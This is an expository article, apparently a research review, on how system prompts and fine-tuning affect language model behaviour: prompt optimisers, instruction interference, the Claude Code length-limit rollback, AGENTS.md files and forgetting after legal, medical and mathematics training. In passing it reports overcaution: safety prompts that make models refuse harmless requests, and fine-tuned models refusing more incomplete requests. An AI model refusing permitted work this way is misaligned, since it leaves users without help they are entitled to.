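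A better prompt may exist even when a search fails to find one. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that the prompt optimiser GEPA made Qwen3-8B only modestly better at tic-tac-toe, and concludes that prompts alone can't close the gap in skill. But a complete strategy for tic-tac-toe fits into a short list of rules that could go in a system prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether GEPA never wrote such rules or the model couldn't follow them reliably. A different optimiser can also find better prompts than GEPA does. On one task in *GFlowPO* (2026), GEPA reached 77.0% and the paper's own method reached 95.3%.

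### Personas and detailed rules

Many system prompts open with a persona, such as "You are an expert accountant". Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which personas made a negligible difference to scores, even when the persona's expertise matched the subject of the question. The results of their own prompt search, SPRIG, are consistent with this. It kept role descriptions far less often than chance would predict, and mostly kept instructions about how to work, such as reasoning in steps or rephrasing the question before answering.

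This makes sense if a prompt helps by supplying information or a procedure. The accountant persona contains neither the shop's returns policy nor a method for calculating a refund. It may well change the assistant's tone, but tone is a default behaviour and has little to do with whether the total is right. SPRIG's evidence is indirect, though, because a search for the best average over 42 tasks would also reject a persona that helps with only one of them.

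Detailed rules do supply a procedure, but they can get in the way of a model that already has a good one. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared three prompts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One contained only the question, and another added a request to think step by step. The third described the model as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and told it to show its steps, use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and avoid common sense. The results, in per cent correct, were:

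| Model | Problems | Question only | Step by step | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 94.0 |

Khan calls this the "prompting inversion" because the detailed rules were the best prompt for GPT-4o but not for GPT-5. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which is one year old. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5 interpreted this as twice as old, as most people would. With the rules, it added two years to one and answered that Ben's phone was three years old. In another problem, GPT-5 with the rules did not assume that lemonade sold "at the same price" cost the same per cup.

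The evidence is stronger for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. On GPT-5, the rules led to 79 errors and the step-by-step prompt to 48, a difference of 31. Even if the two prompts never failed on the same problem, the standard error of that difference would be only about √(79 + 48), or 11 errors. On GPT-4o, the rules beat the step-by-step prompt by four problems out of 100, which could easily be chance. One of the errors that Khan attributes to the step-by-step prompt is also doubtful. The task was to give the next number after 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12, and GPT-4o answered 17, which continues the pattern. Khan marks it wrong because the problem also included a rule that would give 18, but that rule doesn't fit the earlier numbers.

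GPT-5 scored the same with the rules as with the question alone, so the rules lowered its score only relative to the simpler instruction. It is also unclear which model Khan tested, because his label for GPT-5 is dated October 2024, ten months before GPT-5's release. His prompt combined the rules with a persona, so the experiment can't show which part of the prompt caused the errors.

Khan predicts that more capable models will need ever simpler prompts, but the 2026 result on MATH-500 suggests they will still need information they cannot work out themselves. The DeepSeek model gained from detailed instructions that explained how to present its answers for the scoring program, which it could not have worked out from mathematical skill alone. Similarly, a strong model may not need percentages explained, but it will still need to be told that the shop charges $5 for late returns.

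### Why a prompt draws out skills more readily than it teaches them

One explanation is that a prompt gives a model evidence about which of its many training tasks it now has to do. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) studies this idea with small models that predict coin flips. In training, each sequence came from a coin with its own bias, and every bias from 0 to 100% heads was equally likely. A prefix of flips that is 70% heads can make such a model predict as if the coin has a 70% chance of heads. But no prefix can make it predict as well as possible when each sequence comes from one of two particular coins.

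If one coin comes up heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, the right prediction after ten heads in a row is about 80% heads, because the 80% coin is almost certainly in use. The trained model predicts 11/12, or about 92%, because its predictions also allow for coins with a stronger bias. Adding some tails to the prefix would lower that figure but make its predictions worse elsewhere. The limit remained even when the researchers replaced the prefix with freely trained numbers, as in prefix tuning. Fine-tuning the weights was more flexible because it can change how the model updates its predictions after each flip.

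Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derive a limit from the weighted averages through which tokens draw on one another. Let a_ij be the weight that token i of a conversation gives to token j when there is no prompt, and let o_i be the resulting average. Now add a prompt of one token with the value v, and let α_i be the weight that token i gives to it. The new weight and average are

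a′_ij = (1 − α_i) a_ij

o′_i = α_i v + (1 − α_i) o_i.

The prompt shrinks all the other weights by the same factor. If a token gave a weight of 0.6 to the price of the lamp and 0.4 to the discount, and the prompt takes half of its attention, the weights become 0.3 and 0.2. The price still has 1.5 times the weight of the discount. The prompt also pulls the average towards v, which is the same whatever the customer wrote. Fine-tuning can change the ratio because it changes how the model calculates the weights.

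Petrov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny model they trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, which requires it to attend to the largest number first. A trained prefix failed to teach it this, even though such a prefix is more powerful than any prompt made of words. The model kept attending to the smallest numbers, and its output was not sorted. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can draw out and combine skills from training but can't teach a task that needs new patterns of attention.

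This argument is exact only for a single layer whose inputs the prompt has not already changed, such as the first. By the second layer, each token's representation includes some of the prompt's influence, so the tokens may attend to each other differently. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes changed the attention patterns of language models considerably but still performed badly, so it looks for another cause of the poor performance. The formula also takes the text as given, whereas a prompt can lead the model to write out its reasoning, and each step adds text that later tokens can draw on. Large models have also learned to sort in both directions and to do many other things, which leaves far fewer useful tasks out of reach for them than for the tiny model. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, a trained prefix even beat conventional fine-tuning on hard science questions.

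A second limit is the number of different prompts of a given length. Suppose a language has only ten tokens, and each question and each answer is one token long. There are ten billion ways to assign answers to the ten questions, but only ten one-token prompts, so a one-token prompt can select at most ten of those assignments. To make every assignment reachable, prompts must be allowed at least ten tokens, which is as long as a list of the answers.

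*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves more general results of this kind for prompts made of ordinary text. For some sets of questions, no model with fixed weights can be prompted into giving every possible set of answers, unless the prompts are impractically long. If a model fails without a prompt, adding one much shorter than the required answers is unlikely to make it succeed, while a prompt that is far too long tends to produce the same answer to every question of the same length. The paper also shows that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

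These theorems cover arbitrary tasks, including ones whose answers follow no pattern. But refunds follow a rule that the shop can state in a sentence, however many customers ask for a refund. Likewise, an optimiser can often find a good prompt even though finding the best one is NP-hard. Other theorists have proved that prompts can make a model carry out any computation. Their result is compatible with that of Yu and colleagues because their proofs rely on a model designed for the purpose, while a deployer has to work with the weights that training produced.

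### Facts in a prompt and facts in the weights

Facts are the main exception to the idea that prompts can't teach. A model can use a fact in its prompt immediately, and often more flexibly than one it learned through fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, the same information in both ways. For one test, they put the training documents, or a large sample of them, in the prompt. For the other, they fine-tuned the model on the documents, then asked the questions without the documents in the prompt.

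One set of documents described fictional celebrities, for example by saying that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. The test gave the description and asked for the name. With the documents in the prompt, the model got nearly every question right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right. This was worse than guessing because the wrong options included names the model had learned to produce after other descriptions, and it always chose one of those.

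The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller in other tests. Lampinen and colleagues replaced real words with invented ones so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. For instance, it had to infer from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. The prompt still did better than fine-tuning on these reversals and on simple logical deductions. Fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger, consistent body of knowledge about categories of animals and objects. The prompt had almost no advantage on the hardest questions, which were about a category for which the documents gave only one fact. It also did better in a small experiment with an invented mathematical procedure, especially when there were few examples.

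This is compatible with the finding that fine-tuning can express more than a prompt. Petrov and colleagues compare what is possible with the best prefix and the best weights, while Lampinen and colleagues test what the model does after ordinary training, which rewards it for reproducing the documents and not for drawing conclusions from them. Lampinen and colleagues also found weights that handle the reversed questions by changing the training data. They had a model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the documents, and added these to the training set. Fine-tuning then did about as well as the prompt on the celebrity questions and better on several other tests.

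If the shop's system prompt says that the Aldo lamp has replaced the Brio, the assistant can probably answer questions about either lamp. If the shop instead fine-tunes the model on that sentence alone, the assistant may be able to answer "What did the Aldo replace?" but not "What replaced the Brio?" Training examples that state the fact in both directions should fix this.

The study tested only one model, which doesn't reason at length before answering. It compared prompts only with supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how they compare with reinforcement learning. A prompt's advantage may also shrink as the material grows. Lampinen and colleagues found that documents interfered with one another in very long prompts, and for their largest sets they included only one document in eight. A shop with a hundred products can list them all in its system prompt, but one with a hundred thousand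 would have to look up the relevant ones for each question or train the model on them.

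## What else does a system prompt change?

A system prompt applies to every reply while it is in place, so an instruction meant to improve one kind of reply can make another kind worse. The best-documented case in a deployed product is a length limit that Anthropic introduced in April 2026.

### The length limit in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It uses a Claude model to read files, edit them and run commands. Each of these actions is a tool call, and the model can write text between calls. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the new model Claude Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, which helped it with hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic tried to shorten its output through training, product changes and the system prompt. One new line in the prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to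 100 words, "unless the task requires more detail".

Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks and found no loss on the evaluations it ran, so it shipped the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating complaints about Claude Code, it later ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

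The complaints had begun in March, but for most of that time they had other causes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a bug had deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Neither problem involved the system prompt, and Anthropic had fixed both by 10 April. The evidence against the length limit therefore comes from the ablation, not the earlier complaints.

The first tests may have missed the loss because they didn't include the kind of task that suffered, or because they included too few examples of it to tell a small loss from chance. A test of the whole prompt can also miss a harmful line if another new line raises the same score. Ablation can separate their effects, although the effect of a line may depend on the rest of the prompt. Anthropic says the limit hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes. The company doesn't report a margin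 of error or the number of evaluations in the broader set, so the drop could be due to chance. That is less likely because the drop appeared in two models.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it continues to test the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the model less capable go through a longer trial and a gradual release. Anthropic also restricts changes meant for one model to that model. The length limit was a response to Opus 4.7's wordiness, but it also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

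### The same rules can help one model and hurt another

Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, tested system prompts of increasing detail on four open-weight models. The shortest prompt described the model as a skilled code generator and told it to write a working function from a description. Each longer prompt added one rule to the one before:

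1. Keep to the required function signature, which specifies the inputs and outputs.
2. Handle invalid inputs and errors.
3. Think step by step before writing code, but keep the reasoning private.
4. Handle enough unusual cases to pass all the tests.

The models wrote 230 functions in Java and 230 in Python. In some runs, the request also included three worked examples, either the same three every time or three chosen for their similarity to the task. These are some of the results for Java, as the percentage of functions that passed all their tests:

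| Model | Examples | Short prompt | + signature | + errors | + reasoning | + unusual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | None | 32.6 | 35.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | None | 37.4 | 37.4 | 41.7 | 42.6 | 39.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 39.6 | 42.2 | 37.8 | 40.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Same three | 7.0 | 17.0 | 29.6 | 22.6 | 27.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Same three | 14.3 | 20.4 | 25.2 | 26.1 | 29.6 |

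When the rule about errors was added to a prompt without examples, the smallest model wrote 19 fewer correct functions and the 32B model wrote 10 more. The smallest model did significantly worse with each of the three longest prompts than with the short one. A deployer who wrote these rules for the large model and later switched to the small one to save money would probably lose accuracy by keeping them.

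Including the same three examples in every request cut the 32B model's score with the short prompt from 37.4% to 7.0%. With the examples included, each of the longer prompts seems to help a great deal, but the rules recovered only part of this loss. A deployer who always included the examples would see a large benefit from the rules, and might not notice that the model did better without the examples or the rules.

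In Python, none of the differences between prompts was statistically significant when each model gave only its most probable answer. A team that tested only Python tasks could have concluded that the rules made little difference.

### Edits that suit one kind of task

Prompt optimisers produce a record of many small edits and the scores before and after each one. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) used such records to look for edits associated with gains on some tasks and losses on others. Their data came from three optimisers, including GEPA, with five models and 11 benchmarks. For the main analysis, they took 2,095 edits from one optimiser and compared those that added a given kind of instruction with those that didn't. They weighted the edits so that the two groups had similar starting prompts.

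Edits that added phrases such as "make sure to" or "do not" were associated with scores about 10 points lower on arithmetic problems. Edits that added a request for brevity or simplicity were associated with scores about 8 points lower on logic puzzles, but with no difference on arithmetic. Edits that encouraged the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with scores about 6 points higher on multi-step tasks, such as joining the last letters of several words.

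These comparisons don't show that the phrases caused the changes. An optimiser tends to add warnings when a prompt is already failing, and it often changes several things at once. The arithmetic result also came mainly from one benchmark. The unadjusted difference was 28 points on that benchmark and 2 points on the other. The models got about 97% of the arithmetic problems right before optimisation, so their scores had much more room to fall than to rise. Gong and Wen found that room for improvement explained little of the overall pattern. Even so, a deployer should treat their results as a guide to what to test.

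Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026) tested side effects more directly in *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*. They tuned prompts for five tasks in BabyAI, a game in which a model moves around a grid and handles objects, and then tried the prompts on the other tasks. With one prompt, tuned for putting one object next to another, the score on that task rose from 8% to 77%. The score on opening doors also rose, from 54% to 65%, while the score on picking up objects fell from 96% to 91%. Each score comes from 120 games, so the last two changes could both be due to chance.

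No prompt tuned for another task scored above 15% on putting objects together, since advice on picking things up doesn't cover where to put them down. A prompt tuned for putting objects together can contain advice that is useful for other tasks, because the task includes finding an object and picking it up. Prompts tuned for opening doors also transferred poorly, probably because their advice was largely about keys and locks. The study used one model and one game, so it can't show how these prompts would affect an unrelated ability such as writing French.

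### Less room for reasoning

A length limit can reduce accuracy by removing written steps the model would otherwise use. If it has to answer the lamp question in five words, it must give the refund without first writing the pre-discount total.

This could explain the drop in Claude Code and the association between brevity and worse results on logic puzzles. The 25-word limit had no exception for difficult tasks, so it may have stopped the model from writing a plan or noting what it had learned from a file. However, Anthropic didn't test this explanation, and Claude can reason in separate text before it replies.

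A length limit can make a model's answers less accurate even when it leaves enough room for a correct answer. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took questions that a model had answered correctly and added constraints that its answer already met, so the model could simply repeat that answer. For example, if the answer was 80 words long, the new question might ask for 80 words. Across 15 smaller models, adding only a length constraint reduced the share of correct answers from 100% to an average of 77%. A constraint on how to organise the answer reduced it to 85%.

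### Instructions that compete with the task

In the main experiment, Qi and colleagues added five constraints at once, covering length, keywords, style, method and structure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still answered 91% correctly on average across mathematics, code and questions that require several facts. GPT-4.1 mini kept 94% of its correct answers in mathematics but only 51% in code.

Some of this loss is unrelated to the constraints. The experiment uses only questions the models had already answered correctly, so any change to a question can only lower the score. To measure this effect, the researchers reworded mathematics questions to make them as long as the constrained versions. Six models kept an average of about 95% of their correct answers after the rewording and 89% with the constraints. Rewording alone therefore accounts for about half of the loss in mathematics, and the rest is better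 evidence that the constraints interfered with the task.

Attention is one possible cause, since more weight on the constraints leaves less for the question. In mathematics, Qi and colleagues found that attention to the constraints was higher in wrong answers than in right ones, especially near the end. But the higher attention could also be a result of the failure, if a model that has lost track of the problem shifts its attention to the constraints.

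Instructions about format can also reduce accuracy. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), adding one lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 6 to 10 points in every model. The paper also reports that o4-mini, a reasoning model, scored 93% on single mathematics problems without a formatting instruction and 27% on sets of three linked problems with one. This comparison changes both the problems and the instructions, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the formatting instruction.

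### What happens as instructions accumulate

Even a model that rarely breaks any one instruction will often break at least one in a long list. If it follows each of seven instructions 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it follows all seven in 48% of its replies (0.9⁷). Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with up to 12 instructions. Given seven, even the strongest model followed all of them less than half the time, and 12 of the models fell below half with three or fewer.

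Adding instructions also makes models less likely to follow each one. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models up to 20 instructions at once, chosen at random from 22 that a program could check. With one instruction, each model complied about 96% of the time. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of the instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

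Part of this fall was unavoidable because some of the instructions contradict each other. A reply in JSON, a data format that other software can read, can't satisfy nine of the other instructions, such as those requiring headings. In one test with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON and so broke four others, including one that required a summary line. If it had ignored the JSON instruction, it might have followed most of the rest. A shop that adds "reply in JSON" to an existing system prompt could cause the model to break several older instructions without any error message.

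Some instructions also interfered with each other even when a reply could have satisfied both. For about a tenth of these compatible pairs, the model followed both instructions less often than expected from its success rate on each one alone. For instance, it never wrote exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions in the same reply.

Reorganising the list of instructions can help weaker models. Anand and Chattaraj had Sonnet 4.6 group similar instructions, merge those that overlapped, and state which should take priority in a conflict. For lists of 8 to 20 instructions, the share followed rose by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3 for Gemini, with no reliable difference for Sonnet. The list has to be reorganised only once, so a shop could use the new version in every conversation at little extra cost.

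Newer models also have trouble with very long lists of rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules on things such as word counts and required phrases. With 80 rules, no model ever followed all of them in a single reply. This is a demanding standard, since a model that followed each rule 97% of the time would follow all 80 in only about 9% of its replies. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth.

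The length of an ordinary system prompt seems less likely to cause trouble than conflicts and competition between instructions. In a separate experiment, Eliav gave models long documents about an invented world and asked about facts in them. The models' recall stayed nearly perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, which is far longer than most system prompts, and then fell sharply. Close to their limits, the models mostly refused to answer instead of making up facts.

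### Rules applied where they don't belong

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) points out that most studies of long lists don't separate the effect of the number of instructions from the effects of their kind and difficulty. A list of 20 instructions is likely to contain harder ones than a list of two, and more that conflict. One way to avoid this problem is to use only one kind of rule.

*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) tested how the number of rules affects accuracy by having models copy a text of random words while replacing certain words with others. A rule might be to replace "river" with "candle" wherever it appears. As the number of rules grew, five of the seven models made fewer of the required replacements correctly, while the other two hardly changed. Adding rules can therefore reduce accuracy even when the rules are equally simple and don't conflict.

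The same test can reveal what Kutomanov calls misfires, in which a model changes a word that no rule covers. He describes Dipankar Sarkar's analysis of GPT-4o mini's answers, which was limited to the 38% in which every line had the right number of words. Misfires were more common than failed replacements, and in almost all of them the new word was one that a rule would have inserted elsewhere. In 66% of the answers with misfires, the model had also made every required replacement, so a test that checked only those replacements would have given these answers full marks.

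Misfires are harder to count in the other answers, because a model that skips a line will seem to have changed every word after it. Across all the answers, Kutomanov found that 74% of the words that seemed wrongly changed came after the model had lost its place in the text. A text can also contain many more words to keep than to replace, which gives a model more chances to misfire than to miss a replacement.

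The shop's instruction to write out each step of a calculation could have a similar effect. The assistant might start explaining the shop's opening hours in numbered steps, and a test of refund questions would not show it. Similarly, a prompt meant to prevent harmful answers can make a model refuse harmless requests.

### Standing instructions in everyday use

Software developers often keep permanent instructions for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent receives with every task. The file typically describes the project, its tools and its conventions. It plays much the same role as a system prompt, though it isn't always part of one. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model with and without these files, using 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from 12 less familiar ones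 whose developers had written their own files.

Files written by an AI model lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set of tasks and 2 points on the second. Files written by developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the AI-written files increased costs by 20% or more on average, and the developers' files increased them by up to 19%.

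The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests, searched more files and, in the two models for which the researchers measured it, used more reasoning tokens. Descriptions of the project's layout didn't help the agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only what the agent can't learn from the project's ordinary documentation, such as unusual conventions.

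The files may have affected success even though the measured change wasn't significant. For the developers' files, the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that gains on some tasks may have cancelled losses on others. For example, a file that prevents a common mistake in one part of a project could distract the agent from work on another part.

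Long instructions can also have helpful side effects. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a method for finding unintended habits that models pick up in the later stages of training. Adding the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models made these habits much rarer but didn't eliminate them. The prompts may have counteracted the habits by describing the intended behaviour in detail, or the added text may have weakened them regardless of its content.

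## What else does fine-tuning change?

Training a model on one subject usually changes how it handles others. CapTrack, one of the broadest tests of this, covers capabilities, default behaviours and reliability. It used models that had already been trained to follow instructions, like the ones most deployers start from.

### Legal and medical training

Thede and colleagues fine-tuned seven open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 billion to 80 billion weights. They trained separate versions for law and medicine. For SFT they used 60,000 instructions with model answers, half on the chosen subject and half general. For DPO they used 126,000 examples, 40% on the subject. They tested each version on 28 benchmarks with about 19,300 questions and compared its results with the original model's.

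The results are relative changes, so falls from 80 to 76 and from 20 to 19 both count as −5%. SFT did the most damage. Because SFT and DPO had used different data and learning rates, Thede and colleagues also ran a matched test with the same number of examples, mix of subjects and learning rate for both. In that test, SFT lowered the average result by 12.66% and DPO by about 2.7%. They think DPO does less damage because its loss, unlike that of ordinary SFT, compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, which discourages large changes.

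SFT caused larger losses than DPO but did not reliably produce larger gains. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the seven models improved by an average of 2.3% after SFT and 4.3% after DPO in the main experiment. SFT did better than DPO in all seven models at identifying whether a medical text claims that one thing causes another. But when an AI judge compared answers to patients' questions, it preferred the SFT model's answer to the original model's 9 to 42% of the time, compared with 69 to 89% for DPO. This comparison favours DPO because its training pairs included judgements of medical advice.

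Standard tests can miss much of the damage from fine-tuning. After legal training, the 80-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, and 0.7% higher on IFEval, a test of following instructions. But its multilingual robustness, meaning how well it performs in other languages, fell by 16.4%.

Multilingual ability was the most fragile capability in the study. SFT on legal data lowered multilingual scores by up to 29.4% in the Llama family, and even DPO lowered some by about 9%. The models' ability to understand a supplied text and stick to its facts changed little in any family.

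Default behaviours often changed more than capabilities. After SFT, Llama and Gemma models wrote much shorter replies and were more likely to refuse requests that left out necessary information. Compliance with such requests fell by 17.5% for Llama and 54.9% for Gemma. Some of these changes might be welcome, since a law firm may prefer short, uniform answers, and refusing an incomplete request can be safer than guessing. Thede and colleagues count these changes as drift and leave the deployer to decide whether they are harmful.

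Three of the models were also trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on about 41,000 legal examples. The average loss was around 4%, close to that of DPO, but some losses were again larger than the average. The Llama model became noticeably worse at following instructions and keeping to a required format.

### Differences between model families

The same training affected the three families very differently. These are some of the changes after SFT on legal data, in per cent, averaged over the models in each family:

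| What changed | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of replies | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
| Use of bullet points, tables and emojis | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |
| How much of the relevant information replies cover | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
| Following instructions | −2.1 | −13.5 | −2.9 |

Qwen looks safest here, but it was among the families that lost ability in other languages, while Gemma was largely unaffected. A deployer whose customers write in several languages might therefore choose differently from one whose customers all write in English. Larger models didn't consistently forget less, though they were better at continuing to cite the right sources.

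These comparisons have some weaknesses. A relative measure makes a model with high starting scores look more stable than one that loses the same number of points from a lower start. The families also differ in earlier training that their makers haven't disclosed. The results average three rounds of testing on each trained model, so they don't show how much the scores would change if the models were trained again.

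Applying DPO after SFT reversed many of the losses. In the Llama family, the loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and coverage went from 14.1% below the original model to 4.8% above it. Thede and colleagues caution that a recovered score may not mean the ability has returned, since a model can cover more points by padding its answers.

The legal subject matter does not seem to have caused the forgetting. Replacing the legal data with the same amount of general instruction data harmed some abilities less and others more, with no overall advantage. So a shop that trains on varied examples won't necessarily see fewer side effects than if it trained on examples about refunds.

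### Smaller changes, smaller gains

One way to limit forgetting is to change the model less. Thede and colleagues tried this with LoRA and with model merging, which blends the weights of the trained model with those of the original. In its simplest form, merging gives

θ_merged = (1 − w) θ_original + w θ_trained,

where w is a number between 0 and 1. At w = 0 the result is the original model, and at w = 1 it is the trained one.

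Both methods reduced forgetting, but only by giving up part of the gain. As w rose, the merged model did better on legal tasks and worse on the general tests. Raising the rank of the LoRA adapter had the same effect. Several more elaborate merging methods changed this trade-off but did not remove it. This would be expected if a method scales down the whole change, because that shrinks the part that improves legal reasoning along with the part that harms French.

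A deployer may still find a compromise worthwhile if a slightly smaller legal gain preserves a large part of the general ability. The experiments show only that neither method gave the full gain without the usual loss.

### Does training in mathematics help with anything else?

Side effects can also be good. Mathematics is a useful test because its answers are easy to check and skills such as working in steps might carry over to other subjects. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 existing open-weight reasoning models. Many had become better at mathematics without improving elsewhere. Models trained with RL generally carried over more of their gains than those trained with SFT, but the models also differed in size, data and design.

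Huan and colleagues therefore trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in both ways on the same mathematics questions. For SFT, a larger model wrote out its reasoning and solutions, and the researchers kept only those with the right final answer. For RL, the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. Some of the scores were:

| Test | What it tests | Before | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
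| AIME24 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Hard science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Writing code | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting made-up content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods greatly improved mathematics, science and planning. SFT weakened the other four abilities, while RL improved them or left them about the same. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise reports that models trained only on mathematics kept a more balanced set of skills with RL than with SFT, though their gains outside mathematics were limited.

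Some of SFT's apparent damage is probably a change in the form of the model's answers. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right. The SFT model's score of 2.3% suggests that it mostly failed to answer in a form the scoring program could read. In one example, the researchers asked for a short resignation email, and the SFT model's output was full of words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if it were solving a difficult problem. It had learned to reason at length and did so even when the task didn't require it.

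The researchers measured how much each method had changed the model by looking at the tokens it produced. For the resignation email, the original model would have ranked 158 of the SFT model's tokens lower, compared with 14 of the RL model's. RL starts from text that the model itself produces, which may be why it needs smaller changes.

Huan and colleagues also summarise transfer in an index, which can mislead. The index is the average relative gain on a group of other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. One SFT version, trained on solutions without the long reasoning, got an index of 741.5% for other kinds of reasoning, compared with 79.6% for RL. But the SFT version had become worse at coding and medical exam questions. Its high index came almost entirely from the planning test, where its score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, a relative gain of more than 500%.

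### Longer training and better examples

SFT's poor results may be partly due to how long the training lasted. Replying to this work in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the examples, the results were much the same: the model was better at mathematics, slightly better at code and science, and worse at following instructions. They then continued for eight passes, and most of the scores that had fallen ended up higher than before training.

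Answer length followed the opposite course. Early in training, the model wrote very long answers and kept exploring ideas that led nowhere. Later its answers became shorter and more accurate. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model first imitates the style of careful reasoning and only later learns to reason carefully. A team that tested its model after only one pass through the training data could therefore have underestimated how much training would help with other subjects.

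Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the number of training steps fixed, eight passes through 2,500 problems led to a score of 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000 problems. But training for too long, with 16 passes and a high learning rate that never decreased, lowered scores on most tests, including mathematics.

The examples themselves mattered at least as much. These are the results for the 14-billion-weight model after eight passes, in per cent:

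| Training examples | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

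The arithmetic game asks the player to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. It involves no science or programming, but training on it made the model better at both. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model carries over a way of working, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. The human-written solutions often skipped steps, and training on them made the model worse at all four abilities, including the mathematics they were meant to teach.

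A weak model may not benefit. The same examples that improved the 14-billion-weight model had small or negative effects on one with 1.7 billion weights, which kept writing long answers without becoming more accurate.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with RL, using the same questions and number of updates. This time SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on the general tests were mixed. The comparison didn't equalise total computation, and RL depends heavily on the choice of reward. But together with the longer training runs, it shows that SFT can carry over to other abilities too.

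These experiments mostly started from base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. Such models can gain a lot from any training that teaches them to answer questions properly, and they have less assistant behavior to lose. CapTrack started from finished assistants and trained them for one pass over the data, so it isn't known whether more passes would have reversed their losses.

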